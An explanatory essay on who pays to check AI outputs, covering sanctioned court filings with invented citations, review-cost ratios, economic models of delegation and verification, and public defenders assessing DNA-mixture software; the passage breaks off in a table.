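# Who bears the cost of verification when AI outputs require expert checking

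## What checking an AI output involves and who can end up paying

An AI system can draft a legal brief, read an X-ray or write a software patch in seconds and for very little money. Finding out whether the result is correct and fit for its intended use usually takes a person who knows the field. That work is verification, or checking, and whoever does it, paid or not, is the checker. AI has cut the cost of producing an output much more than the cost of checking one, and the checking often falls on people who gain nothing from the output. Court rules, professional codes and statutes tend to name someone who must check, but they mostly leave that person to find the time and money.

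Court filings show clearly how checking works, because judges write down what went wrong. A lawyer might ask a chatbot to draft a brief, the written argument that a party gives to a court. A brief relies on earlier decisions and includes citations so the judge can find them. The chatbot might return a fluent document with twenty correctly formatted citations.

### What the checker has to find out

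Checking whether the cited cases exist has become cheap. Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, runs a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that such a lookup does not show whether a real case supports the point for which the brief cites it, which takes a careful reading of the case, or whether a later court has overturned it. Citators, the services that track later rulings, have so far come with paid research subscriptions.

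The checker must then assess whether the argument is sound. Hicks reports tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Nothing in such a brief looks wrong, so catching these faults requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Someone must also take responsibility for the brief, which is separate from checking it. US courts hold the signing lawyer responsible whatever tool wrote the text. In the Delaware dispute covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief that cited invented authorities, and sanctioned two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

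Software helps most with the checks that were already easiest. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong, so a person checking them would have found more false alarms than real errors. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Most of the models found over 80% of the non-existent cases, but none could reliably spot a wrong page reference, partly because the page numbers of many decisions are available only in commercial databases.

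In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested an even cheaper option, small models that choose among fixed answers for a few cents per thousand questions. Demir removed the correct legal holding (the point a court decided) from 1,670 multiple-choice questions to see whether the models would decline to answer. The most cautious model still picked a wrong holding in 30% of them. It also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did include the correct holding. In practice, each of those would go to a human, so a check that costs almost nothing to run can still leave a good deal of work for experts.

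A lower error rate does not necessarily mean less checking. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early models invented or garbled about a quarter of their citations. The rate was 1.23% for the best mid-2024 model and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, which has since been superseded. The newer models also included more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

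### One output, one system, one company

Instead of checking a single brief, a law firm could test the research tool by running it on a sample of the questions its lawyers really ask and counting the errors. This is called validation, which means testing a system on data from the setting where people will use it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one such result from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A firm can use this figure to judge how far to distrust the tool, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

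A third-party audit covers more than checking or validation. An organisation that neither built nor uses the system examines it or the company behind it. The auditor might look at how the vendor tests its product, or whether the firm's lawyers ever open the cases they cite. Somebody pays for checking with every brief, for validation whenever the tool or the kind of work changes, and for an audit once in each audit period. Confusing the three leads to trouble, since a firm can have a clean audit report and a good validation study and still file a brief that nobody has read, which is unchecked use, or reliance on an output that nobody competent has verified.

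### Who can pay, and in what form

The cost of checking the chatbot's brief, or of failing to, can land in at least six places.

| Possible payer | How the cost can arrive |
|---|---|
| Developer: the organisation that builds the AI system (the vendor, when it sells it) | Building citation lookup into the product and testing it before release |
| Deployer: the organisation that uses the system, here the law firm | Database subscriptions, and paid hours for reading cases |
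| The worker who uses the tool | Reading the cases in time that nobody has budgeted |
| The recipient: opposing counsel, law clerk, judge | Searching for decisions that may not exist |
| A regulator, such as a state bar | Writing rules, hearing complaints, disciplining lawyers |
| The person affected: a client on either side | A lost argument, or a larger bill from their own lawyer |

Money is the easiest of these costs to see. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial providers of legal research routinely charge up to $100 per query. Time is harder to see, particularly when salaried staff such as clerks do the checking. Everyone waiting for the court also faces delays while it deals with citations, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) recorded complaints from judges that the issue distracts from the merits of their cases. Finally,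 some errors go undetected. If the brief gives away a good argument and nobody notices, the client may lose the case. Everyone else is spared expense and extra work, which partly explains why the problem can persist.

*AI Debt* (2026) offers a vocabulary for costs that move in this way. It adapts the software term "technical debt", which means the future repair work that hasty programming creates. AI debt is the accumulated obligation to repair AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it. It has a principal, an interest rate, a debtor and often a "burden bearer" other than the debtor. In the case of the brief, the principal would be the citations that nobody read, and the interest would be the extra work that arises when the error surfaces in front of a judge instead of at the lawyer's desk. The filing lawyer is the debtor, and the burden bearer is whoever has to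 sort out the error.

The debt metaphor is weakest here, because an ordinary creditor agreed to lend and can sue for the money, while opposing counsel made no such agreement. Some of the remedies in *AI Debt* are meant to provide the missing consent or recourse, including registers of unverified work, reviews that a document must pass before it leaves its author, and rights for recipients.

### From the filer to the opponent to the judge

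If reading each cited passage takes 15 minutes, checking twenty citations takes the filing lawyer five hours. If the lawyer skips this check, the opponent and the judge's clerk may each spend five hours on it. A careful opponent would read the important cases anyway, so not all of that time is extra. The extra work is searching for cases that don't exist, which has no natural stopping point, and then persuading the court that they don't exist.

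The problem became famous in 2023, when two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, they had turned to ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made federal precedent hard to reach. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel listed the harms, beginning with the opposing party, which "wastes time and money in exposing the deception", and the court, which loses time it needs for other work. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

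In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, judges on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the checking themselves. Their opinion (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and 5 serious misrepresentations in a single reply brief. The lawyer blamed publicly available versions of the cases, so the court searched the case summaries on three free legal websites for the false quotations. Despite what it called "tremendous effort," it found none. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 to the clerk of court, and none of that money reimbursed the opponents.

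Some judges make lawyers who file AI errors cover some of the other side's costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute covered in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge removed a lawyer from the case and made him liable for up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Such orders shift the cost back only after the opponent has paid for the checking and then for the argument over who should have done it.

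The known cases give only a minimum for how often this happens. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, though he makes a few judgement calls about what to include. Bloomberg Government put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Demir reports that it had reached 2,203 by October 2026, with 1,264 of those dating from 2026. In 933 of these cases, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support, an error that a lookup tool cannot catch.

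Nobody knows how many faulty filings passed unnoticed, and the number of AI-assisted filings is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. However, one of the detectors used flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

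The usual penalty is small. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 US entries involving lawyers and found a sum of money in only 158 of them. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Those sums include both fines and awards of the opponent's fees, and many other entries record only a warning. In a fairly typical case from *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. A judge then found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

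### Checking once or many times

When many people receive the same output, the total time spent checking it depends heavily on whether someone checks it before it is distributed or each recipient checks it afterward. Suppose a university course gives AI-written notes to 300 students. One tutor could check them in 2 hours. If each student instead spends 10 minutes checking, the students spend 50 hours in total, 25 times as long. On these figures, the tutor's check takes less time in total whenever the class has more than 12 students. The comparison is also generous to the students' checks, because it assumes that a beginner can check the notes usefully in 10 minutes.

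Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes the same point about research papers. An author does the work of laying out an argument clearly once, while each reader has to reconstruct it, so the effort of verification is "per verifier". The effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep many bad ones out. AI has removed much of that filter, and Ma argues that the system holds up only while the work of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the research community's capacity.

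In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a compulsory first-year economics module at a UK business school. The module was taught in two halves and examined in one sitting, with 50 marks for each half. In 2024/25, students in the second half received podcasts, question lists and study guides that an AI tool had generated from the course's slides and readings. A graduate teaching assistant, whom the students knew by name, checked every item before release. Students had no comparable materials in the first half, or in either half the year before. Each year had 85 students with a mark for each half, which gave 340 marks to compare.

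Before the change, the second half's average trailed the first half's by 1.75 marks; afterwards it led by 0.59. This relative gain of 2.34 marks out of 50 is the main result, but it came mostly from a fall in the first half's average and is no longer statistically significant without the five lowest scorers from the earlier year. The finding for weaker students is more robust. The second half's share of marks below 60%, a boundary that many UK employers use, fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first half's trend, and that estimate barely changes without the low scorers. About three-quarters of the average gain arose in the bottom fifth of the class.

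Dang and Nguyen attribute the pattern to what they call the judgement burden, the expertise a learner needs to tell good AI output from bad before learning from it. Weak students have the least of this expertise, so they should gain the most when someone else checks the output. This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because no group received the same materials unchecked. The benefit may have come simply from having podcasts and quizzes. Students may also have shifted their revision time towards the half with the new materials.

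The time figures are more directly useful, though they rest on one checker's own estimate. Producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, most of it checking, and the five weeks came to 2.5 hours. That is 1.8 minutes of staff time per student, and with 300 students it would be half a minute. The saving depends on the tutor continuing to check the material. If the volume of material grows and the tutor's hours do not, the verification label can remain after the checking has stopped, as Dang and Nguyen warn. Errors would then return, and students who trust the label would not be looking for them.

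### When the rule names someone who cannot pay

By the same reasoning, the filing lawyer is the right person to check a brief, because the lawyer gains from the filing and can check it once, before anyone else has to. Courts and bar authorities have mostly taken this view. The Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have made filers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped it after many commenters pointed out that existing rules already require lawyers to submit accurate information. UNC Law Library notes that Florida has changed its rules to require filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas.

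But most of the filers in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. In Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. Liu and colleagues observe that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. In Canada, a non-profit publishes the judgments of all the country's courts for free, so one tribunal could fairly say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". No free source in the United States is as complete. A federal court in Mississippi ordered one self-represented man to pay the costs that his invented citations had caused Amazon, but such penalties do not give the next litigant a way to read the cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that hiring a lawyer may turn out cheaper if responsible use of AI comes to require a database subscription.

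The litigant therefore remains responsible for checking the filing, but whoever reads it next does the work. Citations are a mild case because a judge with a library can usually check them in an afternoon. A defence lawyer facing machine-generated evidence, or a small hospital testing a diagnostic model, has no comparable reference to check against. A rule that makes them responsible for checking may assign the work to someone who cannot afford it.

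## When checking is worth its cost, and to whom

Whether checking is worthwhile depends first on the review ratio, which is the cost of checking an output divided by the cost of producing it without AI. At a ratio of 0.1, an hour's work takes six minutes to check, but as the ratio nears 1, checking costs about as much as doing the work, so using AI saves little.

### A form and a judgement

Suppose a clerk at an investment firm needs 30 minutes to find twelve facts, such as the management fee, in a long fund document. An AI tool lists all twelve with the page number for each, and the clerk can check the list against those pages in 5 minutes. The review ratio is 5/30, or about 0.17. For 100 documents, checking takes about 8 hours, compared with 50 hours to find the facts by hand.

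The same clerk also has to classify clients, because EU rules give "professional" investors less protection than "retail" ones. Gathering a company's figures and applying the size tests takes the clerk 30 minutes. Checking the AI's answer means repeating both steps, which takes 27 minutes, or 0.9 times as long. If the AI is right about 89 of 100 clients, checking them all takes 45 hours and redoing the 11 wrong ones takes another 5.5. The total is 50.5 hours, compared with 50 hours without the AI.

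In general, checking every output saves time only if the share of correct outputs is higher than the review ratio. This assumes that the AI's running time is negligible and that a wrong output means starting again.

The minutes in these examples are hypothetical, but *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on both tasks and on four others from the daily work of financial firms. Each model worked in three set-ups: a plain one, one that gave a source and a confidence score for each answer, and one that also made the model check its own output. All four models extracted every field correctly in all three set-ups, but accuracy was lower for classifying clients (88.9%) and reconciling account balances (79.9%).

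The classification task also showed that a judgement can be hard to check. Ahuja's answer key wrongly put one client above the size thresholds, so two models lost marks for a correct answer. Every automated check on the study missed the mistake, and Ahuja found it only because a result looked implausible.

A firm can save time by checking only part of the output. Ahuja estimated how much a reviewer would have to read to keep the remaining errors under 1%, starting with the answers in which the tool had least confidence. The plain set-up gave no confidence scores, so the reviewer had to read everything. With sources and scores, the reviewer had to read 49%, and the errors stayed under the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Self-checking reduced the reading to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain set-up and met the limit in only 16 cases.

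If the clerk could safely skip half of the classifications, checking would fall from 45 hours to about 22, and the AI would be well worth using. Skipping is safe only if the tool's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong. But when the models summarised real fund filings, their confidence scores were barely better than chance at separating correct statements from incorrect ones.

Buyers may not see in advance how much checking a tool will need. In 57 of Ahuja's 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, the tool got a single case entirely right, which is roughly what a sales demonstration shows. Only 32 combinations also met Ahuja's standards for sustained accuracy, consistency, sourcing and useful confidence scores. In the rest, the staff who use the tool would have to make up for its shortcomings. Ahuja, an independent researcher working alone, tested a small sample and did not time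 human checkers. Four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents, which are tidier than real ones, so real reviewers would probably have to check more.

In one subset of *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI draft, a measured ratio of 0.27. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, wrote its drafts about 90 times as fast as the experts. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the review time to show that if an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.7 times as fast. A better or faster model cannot raise that limit unless reviewing also gets faster.

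Reaching the limit would also require every draft to pass. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. The real saving is probably between 11% and the limit, because experts can often repair a draft, and newer models' drafts should need fewer repairs. Both calculations assume that the reviewer catches every error.

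*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that AI agents complete auditors' working papers in 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for human auditors. Those estimates exclude senior review and corrections, so they do not show how much time a firm would save.

The ratio also depends on who is checking. A lawyer who has worked on a case for months can assess an AI-written brief quickly. Someone who has never seen the file has to learn it first, and may take longer to check the brief than the lawyer would have taken to write it.

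### When a worker decides how much to check

Even when checking is worthwhile overall, the person who decides how carefully to check may not bear the consequences of an error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker whose institution judges only the results. The worker chooses what share of jobs to give the AI (d) and how hard to look for errors in its output (s), each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, they redo the job by hand.

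More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The detection probability is the chance that a given amount of checking finds an error that is there. In the paper's main example it is:

detection = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × ability × s)

At full effort, a worker with a checking ability of 1 catches two-thirds of the AI's errors, and a worker with an ability of 0.1 catches one-sixth. The worker gets a job right 75% of the time by hand, while the AI gets it right 65% of the time. The overall chance of success is therefore:

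success = (1 − d) × 0.75 + d × (0.65 + 0.35 × detection × 0.75)

The final part covers the AI errors that the worker catches and then corrects. Doing a job by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − efficiency), or 2.5 units at an efficiency of 0.5. Running the AI costs nothing, and checking costs s, which gives:

cost = (1 − d) × 2.5 + d × (s + 0.35 × detection × 2.5)

The two sides weigh success, failure and cost differently:

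worker's utility = 8 × success − 6 × failure − cost

institution's utility = 14 × success − 12 × failure − 0.3 × cost

The institution has more at stake in each result than the worker does, and it bears less than a third of the burden of the worker's effort. With these numbers, weak and strong checkers both give every job to the AI, but only the strong ones check the results.

| | No AI | AI, checking ability 0.1 | AI, checking ability 1 |
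|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort, s | n/a | 0 | 0.68 |
| AI errors caught | n/a | 0% | 58% |
| Jobs that end up right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's utility | 2.00 | 3.10 | 4.03 |
| Institution's utility | 6.75 | 4.90 | 8.48 |

The weak checker gains 1.10 from the AI, but the institution loses 1.85. The strong checker gains 2.03, and the institution gains 1.73.

The weak checker does not check because the effort would cost more than it returns. Catching an error is worth 8 units to the worker: 10.5 for the chance of getting the job right, minus 2.5 for redoing it. The AI makes errors in 35% of jobs, so catching all of them would be worth 2.8 units per job. At an ability of 0.1, the first bit of effort returns only 56% of its cost. A worker with an ability of 1 gets back 5.6 times the cost at first, and keeps checking until more effort would return less than it costs.

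Even when workers check the AI's work, they may check too little for the institution to benefit from AI. At this level of efficiency, workers begin to check once their ability passes about 0.18, but the institution is worse off than it was without AI until their ability passes about 0.37.

The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. For a given level of checking, each delegated job changes the worker's utility by the same amount, so the worker delegates every job if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. For example, two workers might both have a checking ability of 0.1, but one has an efficiency of 0.71 and the other 0.73. The first gives every job to the AI and checks none of them, while the second does every job by hand. The institution gets 4.9 units per job from the first and 7.1 from the second, and a manager would see no gradual decline between the two.

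As checking ability improves, checking effort rises smoothly from zero among workers with an efficiency of 0.5, who delegate everything whether or not they check. Effort jumps among workers who are fast enough to prefer working by hand to using unchecked AI. At an efficiency of 0.73, once checking ability passes about 0.20, the worker switches from doing every job by hand to giving them all to the AI and checking with an effort of about 0.35. Slower workers' effort can also jump if starting a check takes work, for instance because the checker has to read a whole file before looking for the first error. If heavy reliance on AI carries a small penalty, delegation changes steeply but no longer jumps. With the penalty that Huang and colleagues try, the worker at 0.71 would delegate a quarter of the jobs, and only workers with an efficiency of 0.68 or lower would delegate everything.

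A somewhat better AI can make results worse. Suppose a fast worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.1 does everything by hand. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, this worker switches to using the AI without checking its output, and the share of jobs done correctly falls from 75% to 70%.

Paying people to check helps the institution most when workers have moderate ability and little reason of their own to check. Suppose the institution can observe checking and pays 0.2 units for each unit of effort. A worker with an ability of 0.18, who hardly checks at all without the payment, then catches about 11% of the AI's errors, and the institution gains about 0.5 units per job. The strong checker raises s only from 0.68 to 0.82, and the institution gains less than 0.1. The weak checker still does nothing. Even at full effort, this worker would catch only one error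 in six, so no payment could make their use of AI as good for the institution as work by hand. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because when Huang and colleagues limit the time available, some people who would have worked by hand can no longer do so and turn to unchecked AI.

Huang and colleagues call their analysis structural rather than empirical and apply it to real data only as an illustration. They use 38 chest X-ray cases from one clinician in an earlier experiment. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. According to their model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

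This is weak evidence for the model. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the researchers subtracted an estimate of data-entry time to get a lower cost. They also excluded cases where the clinician overruled a correct AI reading, because the model doesn't account for that kind of mistake.

Huang and colleagues model only two parties, the worker and the institution, so applying their numbers to an outsider, such as a defendant, is an extrapolation. In the model, unchecked use raises the failure rate from 25% to 35%, and the institution objects because success is worth 26 units more to it than failure. If most of the benefit of accuracy and most of the harm from errors went to other people, and the institution's own stake fell below 7.5 units, unchecked use would suit both the institution and the worker. Neither would then have a reason to check, and outsiders would face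 ten more failures in every 100 jobs.

### Checking budgets across the economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do include harm to outsiders, in a theory of the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do. For each task, the theory compares a cost to automate with a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

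cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right. It might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

A firm gains from automating a task if the cost to automate is below the human wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is within its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for that assurance. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrative.

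| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Below the wage | Within budget | Extracting fields from a form |
| Runaway risk | Below the wage | Over budget | Writing more code than anyone can review |
| Human artisan | Above the wage | Within budget | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | Above the wage | Over budget | Negotiating a peace settlement |

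The runaway risk zone grows when automation becomes cheaper and checking does not. Firms may use AI there anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm. Catalini and colleagues call this external cost of unchecked use a "Trojan Horse" externality, since the bad output looks like good output until the damage appears. Its size is:

external cost = volume of AI work × share unchecked × share that departs from what people wanted

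Suppose an AI does 1,000 jobs, people check 600 of them, and 10% of the rest are faulty. That leaves 40 hidden failures. If the AI's output doubles to 2,000 jobs and people can still check only 600, there are 140 hidden failures, 3.5 times as many.

A deployer that bears only part of the harm will check too little. A $100 check that prevents $400 of expected harm is worth doing, but a deployer that bears 20% of the harm saves only $80 by checking, so it skips the check. Liability is one way to increase the deployer's share of the harm.

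Catalini and colleagues give a verification budget only to the firm that uses the AI. Extending their theory to give outsiders budgets too helps explain why the same rule can be realistic for one checker but not another. If a proper test of some software takes $20,000 of expert time, a large company may be able to pay for it, but a person the software has wrongly accused may not. The software would then be in the safe zone for the company but in the runaway zone for the accused.

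### Where future checkers come from

In the same theory, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulated cases, and they lose it at a steady rate. When firms give the routine work to AI, juniors get less practice and later become weaker checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

For example, suppose juniors spend 60% of their time on routine work and 10% on simulated practice, and AI then halves the routine work. If nothing replaces the lost work, long-run experience falls by 43%, and at the same wage the cost of checking any task rises by 75%. If people lose 10% of their experience each year, half of the decline takes about seven years to appear. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money throughout that time, and it may hope to recruit experts trained by its competitors.

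Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly supports it. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, quotes Catalini as saying that "the ladder is breaking". The employment figures suggest that some juniors are losing the jobs in which they would have trained, but they cannot yet show whether experts are becoming scarcer or worse at checking.

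Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate their theory to data. Their core model takes the wage and the verification budget as given, and they only sketch extensions in which these change. Experience has no natural unit of measurement. Multiplying the wage by the feedback delay can also exaggerate the cost, since an engineer who approves a bridge meant to last forty years is not paid forty years' wages for doing so. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker remains responsible for all that time, but this responsibility, though a real burden, is rarely a full-time one. The formula is more useful for ranking tasks by the cost of checking them than for predicting that cost.

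### Whether checking will stay expensive

Both models would matter much less if checking became cheap, as it already is for some outputs. Catalini and colleagues note that people can often verify a result without understanding how the AI reached it, as when a laboratory tests a predicted protein structure. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement. By July 2026, the project described in *EconCSLib* (2026) had fully machine-checked 20 research papers but had done little of this human checking, which the paper calls "expensive".

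Whoever produces an output can also make it easier to check, as Ahuja's tools did by giving sources and confidence scores. Ma argues that even a small improvement is valuable because every later checker benefits. This is probably the most practical way to reduce the burden of checking, but the producer needs a reason to make the effort.

AI could do more of the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks and so create false confidence, but they assume a large penalty for this without measuring it. In *FinancialAuditBench*, all ten models reviewed completed working papers and raised their average quality, although they made some papers worse and did not reliably fix every error. AI review can therefore reduce the work left for people, even if it does not yet replace them.

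If checkers become scarce, their wages should also rise and attract more trainees, but the core model holds wages fixed. Until those trainees qualify, higher pay would make checking more expensive. In one extension, experts' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does, so a more experienced checker costs more per check. Simulated cases could replace some of the practice that juniors lose. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because if a simulation can fully reproduce a task, AI can learn to do that task too.

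A more basic objection is that human checking may stop being useful. Huang and colleagues' main example assumes that the AI is worse than the worker. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the worker 75%, unchecked use would raise the institution's utility from 6.75 to 8.80, and the worker would gain too. Where AI clearly outperforms the available experts, requiring a person to check every output could waste money and even add errors, because a real checker might overrule correct answers.

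Somebody still has to show that the AI is better at that task where people will use it. This validation costs much less per output when the volume is high, but it does not identify which outputs are wrong.

The cost of checking will probably fall faster for some people than for others. A deployer can ask the vendor for sources, records and test access before it signs a contract. Someone outside that contract, such as a defendant, usually has no comparable bargaining power. Without the records, the defendant's expert may have to reconstruct what the system did, which can remain expensive even when the deployer's own checks become cheap.

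## Public defenders and machine-generated evidence

The government pays public defenders to represent people who face criminal charges and cannot afford a lawyer. When prosecutors rely on a DNA statistic from a computer program, or police identify a suspect with facial recognition, the defender usually has to find out whether the result is correct. The prosecution benefits from the output, and the defendant may go to prison if nobody catches an error.

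### Time, money and experts

The US Supreme Court requires governments to provide public defenders but has never settled how to pay for them, as former San Francisco district attorney Chesa Boudin explains in Marketplace's *Why are public defenders chronically overworked?* (2026). Some states run a single statewide office. California leaves the funding of trial lawyers to its counties, which spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar on prosecution. Prosecutors also handle cases in which the defendant has hired a lawyer, so equal budgets would not necessarily be fair. But prosecutors can also use police investigators and public laboratories, which usually have their own budgets.

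Boudin also describes San Benito County, California, where a private firm that handled public defense for a flat fee spent less than five minutes with each client and filed no motions. A firm on a flat fee earns nothing extra for checking evidence. Turning cases away is also risky. In May 2025 San Francisco's public defender, Manohar Raju, told his staff to refuse some new clients because of their workloads. A judge later held him in contempt and fined him $26,000, and his appeal was still pending at the start of December 2026.

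The National Public Defense Workload Study, which RAND published in 2023, estimated how long a lawyer needs for each type of case, including 13.8 hours for a minor misdemeanour and 248 hours for a murder. At those rates, a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year could handle about 150 minor misdemeanours or 8 murder cases. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites older figures of up to 525 misdemeanours per defender in Utah and up to 1,000 clients for some defenders in Louisiana. A defender with 525 cases a year has about four hours for each client, and the same caseload would need three and a half lawyers under the 2023 standard for minor misdemeanours.

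Most lawyers cannot assess software themselves, so they also need an expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court gave poor defendants a right to a psychiatrist's help when their sanity is a serious issue, and many courts have applied the same reasoning to other experts. A defender whose office has no budget for experts generally has to ask a judge for the money and explain why the case needs an expert, which is difficult for a lawyer who does not yet understand the science. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that a lawyer has to become a "mini-expert", which the workload makes very hard.

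Prosecutors can often get an answer before paying anything. In a Pennsylvania gun case, the state police laboratory could not interpret a mixture of several people's DNA, so the district attorney's office sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose TrueAllele software analyses such mixtures. In *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, published in Forensic Magazine, the company's founder, Mark Perlin, writes that a free initial screening connected the gun to the suspect, Hunter Anderson, and that the prosecutor then asked for a full report. The company also helps lawyers prepare for hearings on the software and provides hundreds of exhibits.

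The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) notes that defence teams have used TrueAllele's results to help clear clients, and that Cybergenetics lets either side test the program. But a defender who doubts a result needs someone who can check whether the program is wrong.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

TrueAllele is an example of probabilistic genotyping, which uses statistical models to work out whose DNA a mixture might contain. It is an older kind of technology than a chatbot, but its output is just as hard for a lawyer to check. The analysis has four main steps:

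1. The laboratory copies the DNA at a standard set of locations, called loci, and measures the fragments it finds there. Each variant is an allele, and a person has at most two at a locus, one from each parent.
2. An analyst estimates how many people contributed. Three alleles at one locus suggest at least two people, but small samples can lose an allele or pick up a stray one, and the copying process creates false signals.
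3. The analyst enters the assumed number of contributors and settings for matters such as how far the DNA has degraded. The software then works out which combinations of genetic profiles could explain the measurements, and how well.
4. The software compares those profiles with the suspect's and calculates a likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same data:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

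Suppose a clean sample from one person matches the suspect at ten loci, and 1 in 20 people would match at each. The likelihood ratio at each locus is 1/0.05, or 20. If the loci are independent, the ratios multiply to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. A mixture is less clear. If the data at each locus would arise 30% of the time with the suspect's DNA and 6% of the time with someone else's, each ratio is only 5, and the ten multiply to about 10 million.

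Small errors also multiply. If software overstated the ratio by a fifth at each of ten loci, the total would be about six times too high. Jurors would hardly notice the difference if the true figure were 10 trillion, but they might if it were 20.

In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, federal appeals judge Bove (2026) explains that the DNA mixture on the gun was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it than if another white person had. This likelihood ratio does not give the odds that he was guilty or show how his DNA reached the gun.

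Cybergenetics also ran five other programs on the Anderson data. The figures Perlin published run from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, so the highest is about ten billion times the lowest, though Bove calls the five programs' results similar to TrueAllele's. All five pointed to Anderson, and Perlin describes the two that gave figures in the trillions as the most powerful. The agreement among the five is good evidence that his DNA was on the gun, but much weaker evidence that 11.5 trillion was the right number to give a jury.

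### What an expert needs to see

The best-known dispute over access to TrueAllele arose from a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask, and the state asked a judge to approve the software for use in court. Pickett's public defenders asked for its source code, which shows how the program works, and for records of how it was developed and tested.

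| What the expert can examine | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and validation studies | Whether the approach works on known mixtures | Whether the current version follows the published method |
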